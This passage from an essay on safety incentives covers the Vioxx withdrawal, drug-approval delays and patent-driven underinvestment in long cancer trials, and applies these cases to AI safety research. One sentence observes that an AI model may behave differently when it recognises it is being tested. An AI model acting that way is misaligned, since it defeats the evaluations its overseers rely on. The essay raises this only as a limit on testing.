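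Critics replied that Peltzman blamed the law for too much of the decline, because new drugs had also become rarer before 1962 and in countries without the law. He also judged which drugs were worthless from doctors' and patients' purchases, which assumes that doctors and patients could tell. The regulator's review of about 3,400 medicines already on sale suggests that they often could not. It found more than 1,000 ineffective, although companies had been selling them for years. Brookings accepts that nobody had measured how many lives the regulator saved by keeping harmful drugs off the market.

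The delay came partly from a shortage of staff, not only from the demand for proof. In 1992 Congress let the regulator charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. The regulator approved 259 new drugs from 1993 to 2000, compared with 170 from 1985 to 1992, while still requiring proof of efficacy. That requirement is probably the clearest example in the three industries of a law creating a market for safety research. Companies spend enormous sums on controlled trials because they cannot sell a new drug without them.

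### Vioxx

Trials before approval can miss harm that appears slowly or resembles an ordinary illness. Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and marketed it as gentler on the stomach than older drugs. A trial published the next year found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. In 2004 a longer trial compared Vioxx with a placebo and found about twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug, which earned about $2.5 billion a year, and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

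Patients could not have discovered that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, since heart attacks are common among older people whatever painkiller they take. The trial that confirmed the risk was testing whether Vioxx could also prevent bowel growths, which would have given Merck another use to market. Commercial research therefore exposed the danger more or less by accident. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration broad power to require safety studies after approval until 2007.

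The withdrawal also made the regulator more cautious, according to Brookings. Drugs approved in the first half of 2005 took almost twice as long to get approval as those approved a year earlier, though the comparison does not adjust for differences between the drugs. AI regulators could react similarly to a scandal. Unlike drug makers, however, AI developers keep changing their products after testing, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

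### Cancer trials that finish quickly

Drug companies may also neglect treatments that take too long to research, even if patients would gladly pay for them. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) measured this. A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, and a drug company normally files before trials begin, so each year of testing leaves one less year to sell the drug without competition.

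Suppose the drug would earn π a year while the patent lasts and nothing afterwards. If it takes L years from filing to reach the market and the interest rate is r, the patent is worth

π × (e^(−rL) − e^(−20r)) / r

The table uses invented profits of $100 million a year and an interest rate of 8%. It leaves out a US rule that can restore up to five years of patent protection. The last column shows what the drug would be worth if the company instead had 17 years of protection from the day sales began.

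| Years until sale | Years of patent left | Value under a 20-year patent | Value with 17 years from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | $731 million | $731 million |
| 18 | 2 | $44 million | $220 million |

The delay in revenue reduces the slower drug's value to the company by about 70%, and the lost patent years remove most of the rest. Patients could benefit just as much from either drug, and would continue to benefit after the patent expired.

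Budish and colleagues used cancer research to test whether companies respond to this. A trial that measures survival takes longer when patients live longer. They described one trial in advanced prostate cancer that took three years and another in early prostate cancer that took 18 years. A company paid for the first, and the US government paid for the second. To see whether this was typical, they grouped cancers by type and by how far they had spread, then compared each group's five-year survival rate with its number of trials from 1973 to 2011.

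Groups of cancer patients with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 8.7% less research. This does not prove that trial length was the cause, since companies might concentrate on the patients in greatest need, or early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities. Blood cancers provided a useful test because regulators accept blood and bone marrow measurements as evidence that treatments for them work, so a trial can finish quickly even if patients live for years. In these cancers, longer survival did not go with less research. The shortfall was also greater in privately funded trials than in publicly funded ones, as one would expect if commercial incentives were responsible.

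Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. The figure depends on assumptions about how well the missing treatments would have worked. They also could not fully separate the effect of patents from companies' general preference for quick returns.

This is a more direct measure of commercial distortion than anything available for AI. Acemoglu and Linn showed that drug companies develop more drugs for larger markets, but here companies neglected some patients because trial results would have come too late. An AI lab could likewise prefer a method that improves its next model to one that needs ten years of work. The remedy would have to differ, because AI labs depend much less on patents than on staying ahead of their rivals. They also lack a trusted early measure of success like those for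 blood cancers. Many safety benchmarks mostly track how capable a model is, so rewarding progress on them could speed up the wrong research.

### When buyers rewarded safety

Demand worked best for airbags in the 1990s. Buyers could see whether a car had one, they soon heard how airbags performed in real crashes, and the people protected were usually the buyers and their families. The other cases suggest that each of these conditions matters, since demand was weak when only one was missing:

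- *Visible quality.* Patients took medicines often and suffered if they failed, but could not tell which ones worked.
- *Frequent feedback.* Air passengers bear the harm of a crash and can hardly miss one, but crashes are too rare to show which airline is safer.
- *Harm to the buyer.* Collisions with pedestrians are common and visible, but the victims did not choose the car.

Governments and insurers can sometimes help buyers judge products they could not judge alone. The airbag rule put enough airbags on the road for buyers to learn from experience, and trials let doctors compare drugs that patients cannot judge for themselves. Independent tests could similarly help buyers compare AI models on common failures. Testing for a catastrophe that has never happened would be much harder, because testers would have to rely on warning signs whose reliability nobody has been able to check.
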